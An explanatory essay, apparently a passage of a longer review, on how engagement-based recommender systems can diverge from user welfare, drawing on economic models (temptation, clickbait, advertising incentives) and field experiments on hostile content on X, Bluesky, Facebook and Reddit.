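People seem to have some of this foresight. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Some participants could set daily time limits on their own apps, to take effect the next day. Without being paid to, 89% used the feature, and the group's social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%. Participants would have paid an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Someone willing to pay for such a limit must expect to overuse their apps without it.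 But in their original paper on the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song concluded that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that these problems account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of users and over 100 minutes for 13%. If 31% of the items in the pure-temptation example were unwanted, moreishness would be about 0.47 and net value 3.1 out of a possible 4. The comparison is loose, since the estimate covers whole days of use, but it agrees with their conclusion that the benefits of social media exceed the loss from overuse. They put that loss at about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users benefits worth $50 billion to over $300 billion.

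Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, calculates from purchases that American viewers who paid for a drama series meant to watch for 28 minutes and actually watched for 51. The series had 80 one-minute episodes. The first nine were free, and viewers unlocked the rest with tokens. A $4.99 package covered seven or eight episodes, while a $29.99 package covered the whole series at little more than half the price per episode. People who expect to watch everything should buy the large package, so those who keep buying small ones apparently keep expecting to stop. Some may have started cautiously and then found that they liked the series. But viewers who were still buying the smallest package between episodes 40 and 70, and so already knew the series, also overspent.

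Bao estimates that 49.2% of viewers ended up worse off than if they had not watched. In the two-self model, a visit can turn out badly, but nobody with accurate expectations would start a series that would leave them worse off on average. Bao assumes instead that viewers have no idea the temptation will return. The participants who paid for time limits clearly had some idea, so viewers' foresight probably falls between these two assumptions.

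The reflective self may not always decide whether to open the app, either. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) describes an experiment with 269 teenagers. One group had to wait six seconds whenever they opened a social media app, and could then continue or turn back. They turned back 27.6% of the time, even though they had already sat through the delay. Another group had to state how long they planned to stay, and on average they used 27.2% of that time. This is the reverse of what Bao found, though the teenagers may have set generous limits, and naming a limit may have made them more careful.

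Net value can fall below zero if the impulsive self can open the app, or if users misjudge what a visit will be worth. In the pure-temptation example, a moreishness of 0.9 would then produce visits of 11 items with a net value of −5. The platform would see record engagement and no sudden loss of users, so neither measure would show that the visits left users worse off.

Users who look ahead might also try to teach the algorithm. In the original model, they can object to a feed only by leaving it or staying away. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the model so that they can refuse single items and the algorithm learns from the refusals. Suppose a tempting kind of item holds a user for ten minutes and a more rewarding kind for four. An algorithm that maximises engagement will favour the rewarding kind only if the user accepts the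 tempting kind less than 40% of the time. Tempting items have some value too, which the user loses by refusing them. Shirali proves that users who plan far enough ahead will accept this loss and get better recommendations, while the rest end up serving the algorithm's goal. A small deliberate signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead users need to plan.

### Does the pull stay the same during a visit?

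Kleinberg and colleagues assume that every item comes from the same pool, so the fiftieth is on average as moreish as the first. Their reason is that a platform has far more content than anyone gets through in one visit. That seems fair for the content, but the user may change during the visit.

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, looked for such changes in viewing records from two short-video datasets, one of them with about a million interactions by 10,000 volunteers. They scored each video by how likely the user was to click on it and how much of it they watched. The appeal of further videos rose for about 5 minutes in one dataset and 7 in the other, then faded. This pattern comes partly from their choice of an equation that can produce a rise followed by a decline. Their score measures engagement, so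 it can't show when the videos stopped being worth watching. If the pattern is real, though, a fixed p understates how hard it is to leave early in a visit and overstates how long the unwanted part can go on.

The reflective self's interest may also fade gradually instead of ending all at once. Kleinberg and colleagues model this by making each item worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Suppose the first item is worth 3, the fraction is 80% and the outside option is worth 1. Without temptation, the user watches five items and stops, since the sixth would be worth slightly less than 1. At p = 0.5, the expected length is 6. At p = 0.6, it drops to 5.5, because a user who fears getting carried away now tries to leave one item sooner. Net value falls from 5.1 without temptation to 4.9 at p = 0.5 and 4.8 at p = 0.6. So even a drop in engagement doesn't prove that a feed has become less tempting.

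### Habits, other people and the platform's motives

The model assumes that a visit has no effect on how tempting the next one will be, but the 2020 experiment suggests that it does. Allcott and colleagues paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments stopped it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group. Habits aren't always bad, since people can also learn to get more out of something. But when users already stay longer than they want, habit makes them overstay by more on later visits. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that moreishness doesn't capture this side of addiction and leave it to future work.

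They also leave out harm to third parties. Other people also affect the value of the outside option. Allcott and colleagues suggest that one person's overuse may draw friends into using social media more. If someone's friends spend the evening on their phones, an evening away from the phone is worth less. In the pure-temptation example with p = 0.8, halving the value of the outside option raises the net value of a visit from 0 to 3, even though the feed has not improved and the user is no better off.

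Finally, the model assumes that the platform wants to benefit its users. A platform that wanted only to profit from engagement would choose the same content, so their feeds can't be used to tell them apart. The two should behave differently once they learn that more engagement can leave users worse off, because only the well-meaning platform would have reason to adopt remedies that help users but reduce profit. Bao simulated three such remedies for the drama series: dropping the cheapest token package, setting a default time limit and requiring a break before each new purchase. All three left viewers better off and reduced the platform's profit, from $5.38 per viewer to between $3.88 and $5.13.

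## What changes when users choose, creators compete and advertisers pay?

In the two-self model, the user is shown one item after another and can only stay or leave. On Netflix or YouTube, people often pick from a screen of titles instead. The model also assumes a fixed stock of content, but creators change what they make when a platform changes what it rewards. It doesn't include how the platform makes money. Economists and computer scientists have since built models that add these features one at a time.

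### When users pick from a list

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two properties. One is its value to the user, which they call enrichment. The other is temptation, the item's immediate appeal apart from that value. The user compares the platform's recommendations with an outside option and picks whichever has the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × value + (1 − λ) × temptation

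The weight λ ranges from 0, for a user who always picks the most tempting option, to 1, for a user who always picks the most valuable one. In an invented example with λ = 0.3, the platform has three items, and the user's alternative is to scroll through another app.

| Option | Value | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.1 |
| Drama | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Gossip | 2 | 9 | 6.9 |
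| Another app | 1 | 7 | 5.2 |

If the platform offers only the documentary, the user goes to the other app and gets a value of 1. If it offers only the drama, the user watches it and gets 6. If it then adds the gossip, the user picks that instead and gets 2. There is no limit to how much harm an extra recommendation can do when users are tempted, whereas without temptation they could ignore it and lose a moment at most.

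Recommending the most valuable item and recommending the item that would get the most clicks are both mistakes here, but the first is slightly worse. The documentary leaves the user with 1, while the gossip leaves them with 2. In simulations by Anwar and colleagues, where the platform's items were on average more valuable and less tempting than the alternatives, ranking by clicks also beat ranking by value, because it kept people away from those worse options. One of the researchers describes ordering *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, as a first DVD from Netflix, returning it unwatched four months later, and finally seeing it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

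The best recommendation changes if the user would otherwise be studying for an exam. Suppose studying has a value of 10 and no temptation, which gives it a choice score of 3. All three items have higher choice scores but less value, so the user would choose any of them over studying and be worse off, and the platform should recommend nothing.

A platform usually won't know which alternative the user has at the time. Anwar and colleagues prove that if it knows everything else, it doesn't need to plan ahead. Each time, it should recommend the item with the highest expected value, counting what the user will do if they turn the item down. In the example, the drama yields 6 whatever the alternative is. Recommending nothing yields 1 if the user would go to the other app and 10 if the user would study. So the drama is better unless the user would study more than five times out of nine. The documentary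 is never the best choice, because the user would pick the other app over it but would pick it over studying.

To test the method on real tastes, Anwar and colleagues used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings by about 201,000 people. The data include people's ratings but not which films a site had offered them, so the researchers simulated the offers. They counted a rating of a film outside the sample as choosing an outside option. They assumed that ratings reflected value alone, estimated each film's temptation from the simulated choices, and then ran 50 rounds of recommendations on the resulting artificial users. Their method gave these users more value than ranking by ratings or by clicks. This shows that the method works if people choose as the model assumes, but not that people do choose this way, because the same model generated the choices in the test.

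The method's weakest point is its assumption that the value of a user's outside option is unrelated to its choice score. Tempting alternatives may well tend to be less worthwhile, as in the example. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a platform could use brief surveys to learn what its users' alternatives are worth on average. If the user would study half the time and go to the other app the other half, that average is 5.5. A platform that treated value and choice score as unrelated would then recommend the documentary and expect it to yield 7.25. It would actually yield 5, which is less than the drama or no recommendation would.

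Kleinberg and colleagues also find that extra options can hurt the user, in a version of their model where several previews appear at once. If any preview appeals to the impulsive self, the user takes that item immediately. Otherwise the reflective self picks the most valuable item or leaves. More previews give the reflective self a better selection but a smaller chance of choosing. If each preview has a 10% chance of appealing to the impulsive self, that self takes over 10% of the time with one preview, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The number of previews that maximises engagement therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, but it can also be lower. It is lower in one of their examples, where the user wants a single item, the outside option is worth 1, and items are equally likely to be worth 1.011 or 1.05. One preview maximises engagement, while two are best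 for the user. With two previews, the risk of getting hooked means that an item must be worth more than about 1.02 to be worth taking, so the user holds out for one worth 1.05 and leaves about a quarter of the time.

Anwar and colleagues say their model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Facebook. Posts on X and Facebook take so little time to read that users consume nearly everything the platform recommends and make few choices themselves.

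### When creators compete for recommendations

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who each produce one item and choose how much quality and how much clickbait to put into it. Clickbait here means any trick that raises engagement but annoys users, such as a sensational headline or an insult. Quality also raises engagement, but it costs more to produce. The platform leaves out items with negative net value, which the user would refuse, and shows the most engaging of the rest.

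Suppose that an item made with no effort has a net value of 1 to the user, that each unit of quality adds 1, and that each unit of clickbait takes away 1. Engagement is the sum of quality and clickbait. A unit of quality costs the creator 1 and a unit of clickbait costs 0.1, while a recommendation is worth 1 to the creator. These are some of the items a creator might make:

| Clickbait | Quality | Engagement | Cost to creator | Net value to user |
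|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.98 | 0 |

Creators who want more engagement start with clickbait because it takes little effort. Beyond one unit of clickbait, the user will refuse the item unless the creator also adds enough quality to make up for it, so the items with the most clickbait also have the most quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this positive correlation holds in equilibrium, where no creator could do better by changing strategy alone, provided that all users tolerate clickbait equally and that adding it takes some effort. If users differ in their tolerance, the correlation holds among the items aimed at each kind of user, but not necessarily across all items.

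The extra quality does not benefit users, because the clickbait cancels it out. If the platform recommended items at random instead, effort would not improve a creator's chances, so creators would put in no effort. The user would get an effortless item with a net value of 1. Under engagement-based ranking with two competing creators, the user would get a net value of about 0.003 on average. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random recommendation always gives users a higher average net value if all users are alike and effortless content has some net value. If effortless content has none, users get zero under both systems. A friend's holiday photograph may have some value without any effort, but an effortless tutorial is probably useless.

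The two-self model fits this framework, with span as quality and moreishness as clickbait. Creators who compete for watch time would then raise both together. The result can change when users differ in how much clickbait they tolerate, because content that a less tolerant user only just accepts can still have a positive net value for a more tolerant one. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two kinds of user in which engagement-based ranking beats random recommendation, and others in which it does worse.

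Immorlica and colleagues also prove that making clickbait harder to produce lowers the average quality of what users consume, because creators who put more effort into clickbait have less left for quality. In the example, if a unit of clickbait takes 0.5 units of effort instead of none, average quality drops from 0.67 to 0.14. They therefore suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would no longer have to work out how to game them. But average net value rises from 0 to 0.08 when clickbait takes more effort, because users also see less of it. A platform that followed the advice might get higher-quality content that is worth less to users.

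Engagement-based ranking can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. When users vary widely in what they tolerate, engagement-based ranking leads each creator to aim at a narrow group, and creators have little reason to invest because there are few users to win. Ranking by quality makes them compete for everyone. Engagement-based ranking can't produce less engagement in this way when users are all alike. To rank by quality, a platform would also need a way to measure it.

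To check the predicted correlation, Immorlica and colleagues used a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users answered questions about the top tweets in their engagement-ranked and chronological feeds. The researchers treated the anger that readers saw in a tweet as a measure of clickbait, and its number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation between the two was +0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and +0.09 in the chronological one. It was +0.09 and +0.14 respectively for political tweets, and +0.05 and practically zero for other tweets.

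These correlations are weak. Likes are also a form of engagement, which clickbait raises directly in the model, so angry tweets could collect more likes without being any better. Many other emotions, including positive ones, also tended to go with more likes, which suggests that emotion of any kind attracts them. The survey data are therefore consistent with the theory but are only a weak test of it.

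The theory also relies on users recognising clickbait before they consume it, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Real clickbait works largely because people recognise it only after they have clicked. If users couldn't recognise it beforehand, creators would have less need to compensate for it with quality, and users could lose more than they gain from the content.

### When a few users love what most ignore

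Engagement can mislead a platform even if users aren't tempted and creators don't write clickbait. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick the option they value most. But a click counts the same whether the user mildly likes an item or loves it.

The platform shows two items at a time. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody, apart from some random variation. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small fraction of users, their fans, and −1 to everyone else, for an average of 0, the same as picking nothing. If one user in a thousand is a fan, a niche item is worth 999 to that user. A user who isn't a fan picks something 84% of the time when shown two popular items, but only 76% of the time when shown one popular and one niche item. When fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement never shows niche items, so it never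 finds out who the fans are.

Besbes and colleagues propose starting with one niche item and one popular item. Fans will almost always choose the niche item, so the platform can switch to two popular items as soon as a user passes it over. Users who aren't fans pass it over 91% of the time, so the platform can switch them after only about 1.1 rounds on average.

How much engagement a platform loses by showing a mixed list depends on how much it values the future. If it counts each round as worth 99% of the one before, engagement falls by 0.12% and average value rises by 53.4%. If it cares only about the current round, engagement falls by 10.6% and average value rises by 29.3%. A mixed list reduces engagement only a little because the popular item is still available to anyone who wants it.

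The 53% gain comes from a few fans of niche items, while the typical user is slightly worse off. Popular items alone give each user a value of about 1.86 per round. With one fan in a thousand, the fans add about 1 to that average, and everybody else loses slightly while the platform finds out what they like. The gain is this large because the model assumes that rarer fans value niche items more, without limit. If a niche item were worth 10 to a fan instead of 999, average value would rise by less than 1%. Besbes and colleagues also tried other distributions of value, using a simpler rule that shows a mixed list for a fixed number of rounds and then follows the user's choices. The mixed list still raised average value when the benefits were concentrated in a few users. The case for trying out niche items is therefore strongest where some people care about them intensely, as they might with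 an obscure instrument or a rare disease.

### When advertisers pay

In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, the platform loses almost nothing by serving its users better. By contrast, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) argue in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* that a platform funded by advertising can profit from content that makes its users worse off, if the content makes them want to stay longer. Subscriptions normally remove this incentive, because such content lowers what people would pay for access.

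An invented example, with amounts in cents, shows how people could spend more time on a feed they like less.

| | Harmless feed | Feed with hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Net value of a 30-minute visit | 50 | 30 |
| Net value of a 60-minute visit | 40 | 35 |
| Visit the user chooses | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Advertising revenue at half a cent a minute | 15 | 30 |
| Most the user would pay for access | 50 | 35 |

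Hostile posts make both a short visit and a long visit worse, but they spoil the short one more, because someone who has read an insult may want to stay for the replies. The user then picks the longer visit because it is the better of the two, without any lapse of self-control. A platform that sells advertising earns twice as much from the hostile feed, while one that sells access can charge more for the harmless feed.

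Hostile posts may drive some users away, so an advertising platform profits from such posts only if the users who stay spend enough extra time to make up for the loss. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment in which hiding toxic posts reduced both the time users spent and the number of ads they saw.

A subscription may not remove the incentive to show harmful content if people care how active everyone else is. In an online appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues show that harmful content can then be profitable under subscription too. It makes the platform less pleasant for each user, but if it keeps everyone there longer, each user may pay more for access because the others are more active. Suppose every minute that others spend on the platform is worth 0.6 cents to a user. Adding this to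 the value of each feed makes access to the harmless feed worth 50 + 18 = 68 cents and access to the hostile feed worth 35 + 36 = 71 cents, so a subscription platform would now choose the hostile feed too. Users in this example still gain overall, because the extra activity makes up for the unpleasant posts. The exception applies only if harmful content raises total engagement and the platform has a large user base that is not too sensitive to price, so it is more relevant to a social network than to a film library.

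The appendix also shows that an advertising platform may profit from showing harmful posts while publicly removing some of them. If users like to see rule-breakers punished, removals can attract people and keep them engaged. So a platform's removals are poor evidence that it doesn't gain from the posts it leaves up.

The argument for subscriptions depends on people knowing, when they decide whether to pay, how much harmful content will hurt them. Someone who expects to watch one episode and watches five may overestimate what a subscription is worth. Charging users also isn't enough to protect them. The viewers in Bao's study of a drama series paid by the episode, so the seller made money each time they failed to stop. A flat fee removes that incentive, but a subscription company may still treat long viewing as a sign that customers will renew. In 2017, Reed Hastings, then chief executive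 of Netflix, described sleep as one of the company's competitors.

Newspapers that earn money from both advertising and subscriptions let researchers test whether the same articles help both. Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, followed the registered readers of a leading European newspaper for 40 weeks in the late 2010s. They used weekly changes in what the editors published to separate the effect of articles from readers' existing tastes. They also used a national election to compare domestic readers with the paper's readers in a neighbouring country with the same language, where the election mattered less. When the paper ran more polarising articles, readers spent more time on the site but were no more likely to subscribe. Around the election, such articles reduced new subscriptions and led more subscribers to cancel. The contrast between time spent and subscriptions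 was sharpest for emotionally charged articles that set "us" against "them".

Yan and Miller calculate that one extra click on a polarising article loses a newspaper at least 59 times as much in subscriptions as it earns in advertising. That figure is doubtful, because they estimate that one extra click on the most emotionally charged articles during the election lowered a reader's weekly chance of subscribing by 1.6 percentage points, when the average chance was only 0.63%. The direction of the effect is more credible, and it supports the claim that time spent and willingness to pay can respond differently to the same content. It doesn't show that the articles harmed anyone, since readers may choose not to subscribe to a newspaper that did them good.

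Advertising can also harm users by influencing what they buy. In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025) model a platform where some users think ads are more informative than they are. These users buy too much, and their extra demand raises prices for everyone else. Both groups are worse off than they would be under subscription. This harm can occur without any harmful content in the feed, so removing such content would not prevent it.

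### Where the models agree and conflict

In all of these models except the one of misleading ads, platforms can gain engagement while their users lose value. The reasons differ, so fixing one problem can leave the others in place. For example, a subscription platform has less reason to show hostile posts, but if it ranks by clicks, it will still recommend gossip over drama and overlook fans of niche items.

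The two-self model and the model of competing creators strengthen the case for subscriptions. In the two-self model, if feeds differ only in moreishness, the one with the longest visits has a net value of zero. In the other model, competition between creators drives net value close to zero when users are alike. People who foresaw this would pay nothing for access, so a company that relied on flat fees would have to rank by something other than engagement. A company funded by advertising could keep ranking by engagement because its users would still visit.

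Besbes and colleagues assume that a user who clicks on the niche item instead of the popular one values it more, but in Anwar and colleagues' model, the user may simply have found it more tempting. By including an untried lecture on medieval music in a mixed list, a platform will probably find the few people who love such lectures. But if the untried item is a conspiracy video that many people can't resist, the platform will mistake those people for fans and show them more such videos.

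They also differ on whether tempting content tends to be bad. In their simulations, Anwar and colleagues made the more tempting items somewhat less valuable. Immorlica and colleagues predict that the items with the most clickbait will also be the best made. If they are right, a platform that demoted everything with a sensational headline would also demote its best-made items, at least until creators stopped using such headlines. Their prediction is about creators who compete for recommendations and can put effort into quality, so it has little bearing on an angry post that someone wrote in half a minute without thinking of an audience.

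## Is hostile content engaging but harmful?

Many critics give insults and political outrage as their first example of junk food in a feed, meaning posts that engage readers but are bad for them. They also complain that these posts harm other people, for instance by turning supporters of rival parties against each other. The two complaints need separate evidence, because a feed that makes people think better of their opponents may still be tiresome to read.

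Since 2022, researchers have tested both complaints with little or no help from the platforms. They usually ask volunteers to install a browser extension that can record their feed or rearrange it before they see it. This works on real feeds, but only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Most of the volunteers have been American, and several of the experiments took place around the 2024 presidential election, when feeds presumably had more angry posts than usual.

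### What engagement-based ranking selects

People who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking, so a fair test has to compare two rankings for the same person. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) did this for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users read both sets in random order and said how angry each author seemed, how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. Many took part more than once, which produced the 1,730 sets of answers that Immorlica and colleagues later used to test their theory of clickbait.

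The ranked tweets came across as angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how much something normally varies, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 SD small and one of 0.5 SD medium. Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75 SD. Of the ranked political tweets, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. The ranked tweets also made readers angrier and left them feeling worse about the other side.

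But readers also felt slightly sadder, more anxious and happier after the ranked tweets than after the chronological ones. Because platforms test their rankings on whether users come back, Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked tweets would make people happier and less angry, but only the prediction about happiness was correct.

Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 SD), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political ones (by 0.18 SD). The non-political tweets presumably account for the overall preference, which hides this difference between kinds of content, as the pooled correlation did for gossip and science clips in the first section. Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Political tweets therefore look like junk food, since the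 ranking that raises engagement picks the ones people want less. But Twitter measured time spent on the whole feed, so users may have stayed longer for the other tweets and merely put up with the political ones.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. From the twenty or so tweets that each user had rated, they picked the ten the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than Twitter's. It contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side. Many readers apparently minded attacks on their own side more than attacks on their opponents. If they would still feel that way on reflection, a tweet that insults their opponents has value for them, regardless of its effect on other people.

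The pool of tweets was small, and engagement-based ranking had selected about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets that readers wanted equally by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. The volunteers were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and they had to rate tweets they might normally have scrolled past.

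Bluesky, a smaller network similar to Twitter, lets outsiders supply their own feeds. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues used this to control the ranking themselves, in a study that *Nature* published in 2026. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first and one reduced the reach of extreme users. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and by nearly 80% after it. Brady's team built its own engagement-based ranking to resemble those of large platforms, so the result suggests that Twitter's ranking is not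 the only one that favours anger.

### Do people stay for the hostility?

A ranking can select hostile posts even if people stay on the platform for something else. To test whether the hostile posts themselves keep people on a platform, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid them in the 2022 field experiment mentioned in the previous section. They recruited 742 people who used social media heavily on desktop computers, and recorded what they did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks. Over the next six weeks, the researchers used the extension to hide toxic text from one group without telling them. It hid any text that software predicted more than 30% of people would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion. This removed 7% of all posts, comments and replies.

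The group with the cleaner feeds spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9.2%, and saw 27% fewer ads there. Across the three platforms, a combined measure of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect that was strongest on Facebook and weakest on YouTube.

These users also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. So it is unclear whether they saved any time, and someone who leaves Facebook to read arguments on Reddit may gain nothing.

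In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showed posts to 4,120 people and varied how toxic the posts were. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to click through to the comments, although they earned nothing extra by clicking. To measure value, the researchers asked how much money people would need to read similar posts in a future task. They found suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Swearing in a post hardly changed the amount people asked for. People also found the hateful post less entertaining than the neutral one, and the profane post more entertaining.

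A filter for "toxic" posts therefore catches at least two kinds of content: hateful posts, which may be junk food for the reader, and posts with swearing, which seems to add enjoyment without reducing value. In the abstract of their May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still report that toxic posts arouse curiosity, but they no longer draw a conclusion about value.

Other researchers have found that people engage about as much when their feeds are less hostile. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* and published in *Science* in 2025. They used a language model to check political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between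 the parties. Posts with at least four of these made up about 11% of feeds. For a week, a browser extension moved such posts far down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, likes, reposts or replies.

The differences mostly went in the direction one would expect if hostility were engaging. For example, the rate of likes was 4.15% when hostile posts moved down and 4.96% in the unchanged feeds. But chance could easily explain this. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, while hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones, so people may be drawn to politics more than to hostility.

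Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an account of the study from Brady's business school, reports that hardly any of the 2,000 participants on Bluesky engaged with toxic or emotionally charged posts. Small groups wrote most of the extreme posts on the network and supplied most of the likes and replies, and the engagement-based ranking then spread those posts to everyone else. Unlike people who overeat junk food, most people on Bluesky saw hostile posts because of what others engaged with, not because their own self-control lapsed.

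*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months from September 2024. The researchers tested five new rankings, three of which they chose through a contest.

- One moved up posts with constructive qualities such as compassion and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
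- A third replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that contradict stereotypes of the two parties.
- The last added news from 95 credible outlets of differing politics.

On average across the five rankings, users spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The researchers say in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that they don't know why the platforms differed. The loss of time on Facebook agrees with the 2022 experiment, but these rankings changed much more than the amount of hostility, and almost any departure from a ranking tuned for engagement might reduce time on a platform. The gain on X is harder to dismiss, because if outsiders using a browser extension can make feeds more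 constructive and hold people longer, then X's own ranking was not getting all the engagement it could, and hostile posts were not essential to it.

### Why people reply to posts they dislike

A platform may also overrate hostile posts because it counts an angry reply as a sign of interest. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants stated how much they cared about each of 19 principles, such as caring, tradition and rule-following, and a language model identified which of them each post expressed. The researchers could then correlate each user's priorities with those in the posts the user liked, reposted or replied to, and with those in the posts X's ranking promoted.

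| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the user reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |
| Posts X's ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People like and repost things they agree with, but whether they reply depends little on agreement. Democrats replied slightly more to posts that clashed with their principles. Posts from accounts people chose to follow matched their principles fairly well, with a correlation of +0.30. But of those posts, X's ranking tended to promote the ones that matched less well.

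Replies made up only 6.8% of participants' actions, but X's published weights counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Suppose that a user takes 1,000 actions, 68 of them replies, and that every other action counts as much as a like. At the maximum weight, the replies contribute 68 × 27 = 1,836 points, about two-thirds of the total, and everything else contributes 932. If the user mostly replies to argue, X will show them more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues describe this as a flywheel, and suggest that it turns faster for Democrats because much of what people post and share on X expresses Republican values.

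They did not test this explanation by experiment, and they had little data on replies. Of their 961 usable actions from 149 people, 6.8% would be only about 65 replies. The correlations for replies are also close to zero, so it would be fairer to say that replies carry little information about people's principles than that people reply to what they oppose. The party difference may also have another cause. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that X's ranking promoted conservative posts in 2023, which would produce a worse match for Democrats even if nobody replied to anything.

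A user's principles also differ from what benefits the user. Someone who cares about tolerance may find it well worth the time to read and answer an intolerant post by a local politician, and might even choose to do so on reflection. But the platform can't tell from the reply whether the user wants another such post tomorrow.

X may since have fixed part of the problem. Responding to the study in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get attention. In July, X made predicted replies count 15 times as much on friends' posts, which according to Bier reduced ragebait by a factor of about ten. Bier did not say how X had measured this. If the figure is right, replies are a useful signal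 mainly between friends, and a platform can remove much of the hostility by treating replies between strangers differently.

### Does a less hostile feed feel better?

Four experiments have made feeds less hostile or more constructive and then asked people how they felt.

| What the researchers did | Duration | What users reported |
|---|---|---|
| Moved hostile political posts down on X | 1 week | Less anger and sadness while scrolling |
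| Reduced the reach of extreme users on Bluesky | 8 weeks | More enjoyment after the election |
| Re-ranked or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X | 6 months | Slightly worse experiences |
| Hid toxic posts and comments on several platforms | 6 weeks | More anxiety and depression |

On X, Piccardi and colleagues placed short questions about emotions in the feed. With fewer hostile posts, people rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness almost 4 points lower. With more hostile posts, both rose by similar amounts. Calm and excitement did not change. When the researchers asked again at the end of the week, they found no significant differences, so the anger seems to pass quickly. Still, the answers in the feed show that hostile posts can be unpleasant to read even when people keep reading at the same rate.

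On Bluesky, users of the feed that held back extreme accounts enjoyed the platform more after the election than users of the engagement-based feed. It is unclear why. Kellogg Insight describes a feed that only reduced the prominence of the loudest accounts, regardless of content, while Northwestern University describes one that also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Bluesky's users also lean left, and many may have welcomed a break from politics after their side lost the election.

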